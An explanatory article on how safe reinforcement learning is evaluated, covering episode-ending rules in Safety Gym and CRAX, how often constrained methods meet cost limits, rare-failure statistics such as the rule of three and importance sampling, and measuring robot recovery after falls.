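Suppose a warehouse robot collects parcels in episodes of 1,000 steps. A fast policy collects 3 parcels per 100 steps and has a 1% chance of a violation on each step. A careful policy collects 2 parcels per 100 steps and has a 0.1% chance. If violations are independent and each carries a penalty of 1, the average scores per episode are as follows.

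| | Fast policy | Careful policy |
|---|---|---|
| Episode continues: parcels | 30 | 20 |
| Episode continues: cost | 10 | 1 |
| Episode ends: parcels | 3.0 | 12.6 |
| Episode ends: cost | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Episode ends: steps completed | 100 | 632 |

If episodes continue after a violation, both policies stay within the cost limit of 25 and the fast one ranks higher. If episodes end at the first violation, the careful policy collects four times as many parcels as the fast one. But the fast policy then looks only 1.6 times as dangerous as the careful one, instead of 10 times, because its cost can't exceed 1 and it is exposed to danger for fewer steps. The limit of 25 also becomes meaningless, since no policy could exceed it.

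Dividing the cost by the number of steps removes the distortion in this example. Under either rule, the fast policy has about 10,000 violations over a million steps and the careful one has about 1,000. Real tasks are more complicated because a reset moves the robot away from danger, while a robot that carries on may be in a worse position than before.

The ending rule may also have affected a published ranking of two methods. In the version by Nangue Tasse and colleagues, constrained policy optimization (CPO) accumulated less cost than a Lagrangian method. They wrote that this agreed with the original Safety Gym results, but in Ray and colleagues' tables of those results, the Lagrangian method had the lower cost. On tasks with the same robot, its cost rate was 27% of that of an agent that ignored safety, compared with 51% for CPO. The ending rule may not be the cause of the difference, because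 Nangue Tasse and colleagues had also lowered the cost limit from 25 to 0.

CRAX mixes the two rules. A violation such as entering a hazard lets the episode continue, but a fall ends it for most of the legged robots. Only one of the eight tasks adds a cost for the fall itself. If each step of speeding costs 1, a humanoid that falls within 24 steps stays under the limit of 25 no matter how fast it moves. It would therefore look safe if judged by cost alone, though its low reward would reveal the problem.

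### How often agents meet their limits

Ray and colleagues used Safety Gym to compare CPO with two Lagrangian methods, which adjust a penalty during training. CPO calculates a new penalty at each update, which is meant to keep the agent within the cost limit throughout training. They divided each result by PPO's, which ignored costs. The averages across all 18 tasks were as follows:

| Method | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost rate |
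|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring costs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The Lagrangian methods roughly met the limit, while CPO exceeded it on almost every task. This contradicted the paper that introduced CPO, and Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors. They ranked any agent that meets the limit above any agent that doesn't, which puts CPO last among the three. But an agent that does nothing can also rank well under this rule. On tasks with a four-legged robot, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier earned an average return of 0.00. Ray and colleagues trained each method only three times per task and tuned the settings by hand.

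Tomilin and colleagues (2026) tested seven safe learning methods and ordinary PPO on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten training runs for each. They call a method safe on a task if its average cost is below 25.

| Method | How it handles costs | Safe, level 1 | Safe, level 2 | Safe, level 3 | Best safe reward, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | Lagrange multiplier | 88% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
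| FOCOPS | limits each policy update | 75% | 88% | 88% | 6 |
| PPOPID | more responsive multiplier | 100% | 50% | 88% | 1 |
| P3O | penalty that grows after violations | 62% | 75% | 75% | 8 |
| CRPO | alternates between reward and cost | 75% | 62% | 38% | 3 |
| PPOCost | subtracts costs from reward | 88% | 38% | 25% | 1 |
| PPOSauté | tracks the remaining allowance | 38% | 25% | 12% | 1 |
| PPO | ignores costs | 25% | 12% | 0% | 2 |

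The seven safe learning methods met the limit in about two thirds of cases. PPOLag met it most often but rarely earned the highest reward. PPOCost did poorly on the harder tasks, but this isn't strong evidence against penalties, because PPOCost doesn't adjust its penalty to the limit. On two of the level 1 tasks, PPO stayed within the limit without being a safe learning method, so meeting the limit on those tasks isn't evidence that a safe method works.

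The rankings by reward are less reliable than the safety results. Changing one ordinary PPO setting raised the reward of three methods on a box-pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. Reliability also depends on the number of training runs. The average 95% confidence interval extended 40% above and below the mean score with three runs per method, and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower after three runs than after 20 because the first three happened to produce similar scores.

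Methods that learn only from recorded data seem to exceed their cost limits more often. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) compares its own method with four others on five navigation tasks. The other four stayed within the limit in 7 of 20 cases, and one of them exceeded it more than eightfold on one task. The new method's average cost was within the limit on all five tasks. On one task, that average was 0.79 times the limit with a standard deviation of 2.10, so some results must have been well above the limit.

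A pass or fail result also doesn't show how close an agent came to the limit. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), PPO with a Lagrange multiplier had average costs between 18.5 and 20.8 on six tasks with a limit of 20. It failed two of them, by less than 4%. The costs were all close to the limit because agents tend to use most of the cost they are allowed. On the two hardest tasks, a limit of 20 was so strict that every method's return fell to near zero.

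Agents can also score poorly because their training objective and the benchmark define safety differently. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* trains agents to survive without violations, while Safety-Gymnasium scores them on total cost. On one car task, a simplified version of the paper's method either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward, depending on the settings.

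### How many episodes show that failures are rare

If a policy fails in a fraction $p$ of episodes, the chance of $n$ independent episodes without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after $n$ clean episodes, one sets this chance to 5% and solves for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is a 95% upper confidence bound, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. Showing that a policy fails less than once in a thousand episodes therefore takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure. At 20 deliveries a day, the delivery robot would need 150 days without a fall. If it fell once during the test, it would need about 4,750 deliveries in total to support the same claim.

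Benchmarks often use few test episodes. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of industrial planning problems, averages its main results over 10. This is reasonable for its tasks without randomness, where repeated runs give nearly the same result. In a random task, 10 episodes without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

Averages have the same problem when a few episodes account for most of the cost. Suppose a robot gets stuck in a forbidden area for all 1,000 steps in 3% of its episodes, at a cost of 1 per step, and is otherwise safe. Its true average cost is 30 per episode, above a limit of 25. Tomilin and colleagues test each policy on 128 episodes. In a test of that size, the robot would have three or fewer bad episodes, and therefore pass, 46% of the time.

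The rule of three applies to one fixed policy under the conditions of the test. If researchers train ten policies and test each on 300 episodes without a failure, the 3,000 episodes are evidence about the average policy that their method produces, but one of the ten could still be much worse than the others. Choosing a policy by its test result also invalidates the bound. A policy that fails in 0.3% of episodes has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 without a failure. If researchers test 20 such policies, there is a 64% chance that at least one completes its test without a failure, and its next 1,000 episodes will probably include about three failures.

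Comparing two policies that rarely fail takes even more data. Researchers need roughly 23,500 episodes per policy to distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from two in a thousand, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Making failures more common in a simulator

Researchers can reduce these numbers by testing under conditions that make failure more likely. Importance sampling does this and then corrects for the change. If $P(x)$ is the probability of conditions $x$ in normal use and $Q(x)$ is their probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is

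$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{episode } i \text{ fails}]\; \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}.$$

Each failure counts for less if its conditions were more common in the test than in normal use.

Suppose the delivery robot falls only if the floor is wet and someone bumps into it. The floor is wet on 1% of deliveries, someone bumps into the robot on 2%, and when both happen it falls half of the time. The failure rate is $0.01 \times 0.02 \times 0.5$, or one in 10,000. An ordinary test would need about a million deliveries to estimate this rate with a standard error of 10%. Now suppose the simulator makes the floor wet half of the time and, independently, has someone bump into the robot half of the time. The robot then falls in 12.5% of episodes, and each fall has a weight of

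$$\frac{0.01}{0.5} \times \frac{0.02}{0.5} = 0.0008.$$

The estimate is still correct on average, since $0.125 \times 0.0008 = 0.0001$, but about 700 episodes now give the same precision as a million did before.

The method can give false confidence if the tester overlooks a cause of failure. Suppose a wheel also locks and makes the robot fall on one delivery in 10,000, always on a dry floor with nobody nearby. This doubles the true failure rate. Those conditions occur in only a quarter of the test episodes, so 700 episodes have a 98% chance of including no such fall. The estimate would typically be half the true rate, with a small standard error.

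Adversarial search looks for failures by varying the test conditions, measuring how close the robot comes to failing, and concentrating on the conditions that bring it closest. Suppose a robot falls only if it is pushed during one particular 1% of its stride and from one particular direction out of 36. Random pushes would take 3,600 attempts on average to find the failure. If the robot tilts noticeably whenever the timing is right, even when the direction is wrong, a search can first try 100 moments and then 36 directions, which takes at most 136 attempts. Without a warning sign like the tilt, the failure is as hard to find as it is with random pushes.

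A search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen. The push it finds may be one that no person would ever give, and finding no failure doesn't prove that the policy is safe. Zolfagharian and colleagues note that testing before deployment isn't guaranteed to uncover every unusual case, and they also recommend monitoring agents in use.

Both methods depend on the simulator. The tester must set the conditions, which on a real robot would mean causing accidents on purpose. Importance sampling also requires the true probability of each condition. For example, if wet floors are twice as common as the tester assumed, the estimated failure rate should be twice as high. If the simulator models friction or sensors wrongly, a search may find falls that could not happen and miss ones that could.

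### Measuring behaviour after a failure

Neither Safety Gym nor CRAX has a separate score for what an agent does after a failure. Safety Gym counts the steps a robot spends in forbidden areas, so leaving quickly lowers the total. But a total of 20 can mean one visit of 20 steps or twenty visits of one step, and only the first suggests that the robot has trouble getting out. The forbidden areas also have no physical effect, so a robot that enters one can still drive normally. In CRAX, the episode usually ends when a robot falls, so the robot can't act afterwards.

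Some researchers define safety in terms of recovery. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Gu, Yang and colleagues, describes a definition under which an agent must be able to return to every state it has visited, so that all its errors are reversible. Ray and colleagues reject this as a general standard because it rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. A surgeon's cut is irreversible, for example, as is an intended reaction in a chemical plant. The definition also requires only that an agent be able to return, so a measure of recovery has to record whether it does.

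Studies of robots that get up after a fall usually report a success rate, but this rate depends on the falls tested. If a robot learns to avoid the falls that are easy to recover from, the hard ones remain, so its success rate can drop while it becomes safer. Suppose one delivery robot falls on 1% of its deliveries and gets up 95% of the time, and another falls on 0.1% and gets up 70% of the time. The second has a lower success rate, but it is left on the floor only once in about 3,300 deliveries, compared with once in 2,000 for the first.

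Average recovery time can mislead if researchers count only the successful attempts. A robot that gets up in 5 seconds after half of its falls, and never after the rest, has an average of 5 seconds. A robot that takes 5 seconds after half of its falls and 20 seconds after the rest has a worse average, 12.5 seconds, even though it always gets up. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the share of falls each robot recovers from within 10 seconds and within 30 seconds. Both robots recover from half of their falls within 10 seconds, but only the second recovers from all of them within 30.

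Further damage is the hardest to measure because it includes harm to people and objects as well as to the robot. A test for the delivery robot could start when it loses its balance and leave its policy running. The test would record the force of each later impact, what the robot hit, how long it took to come to rest, whether it called for help, and whether it fell again on the same delivery. A benchmark that rewarded only getting up would penalise a robot for staying still when it is lying against a person.

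The test would also need to start from realistic failures. Dropping a robot in random poses easily produces many falls, but they may differ from the falls that its own policy causes. Researchers could instead save the simulator's state whenever the policy fails, then test several recovery policies from the same saved states. They would still have to report how often each complete system falls, because an agent that can recover may take more risks.
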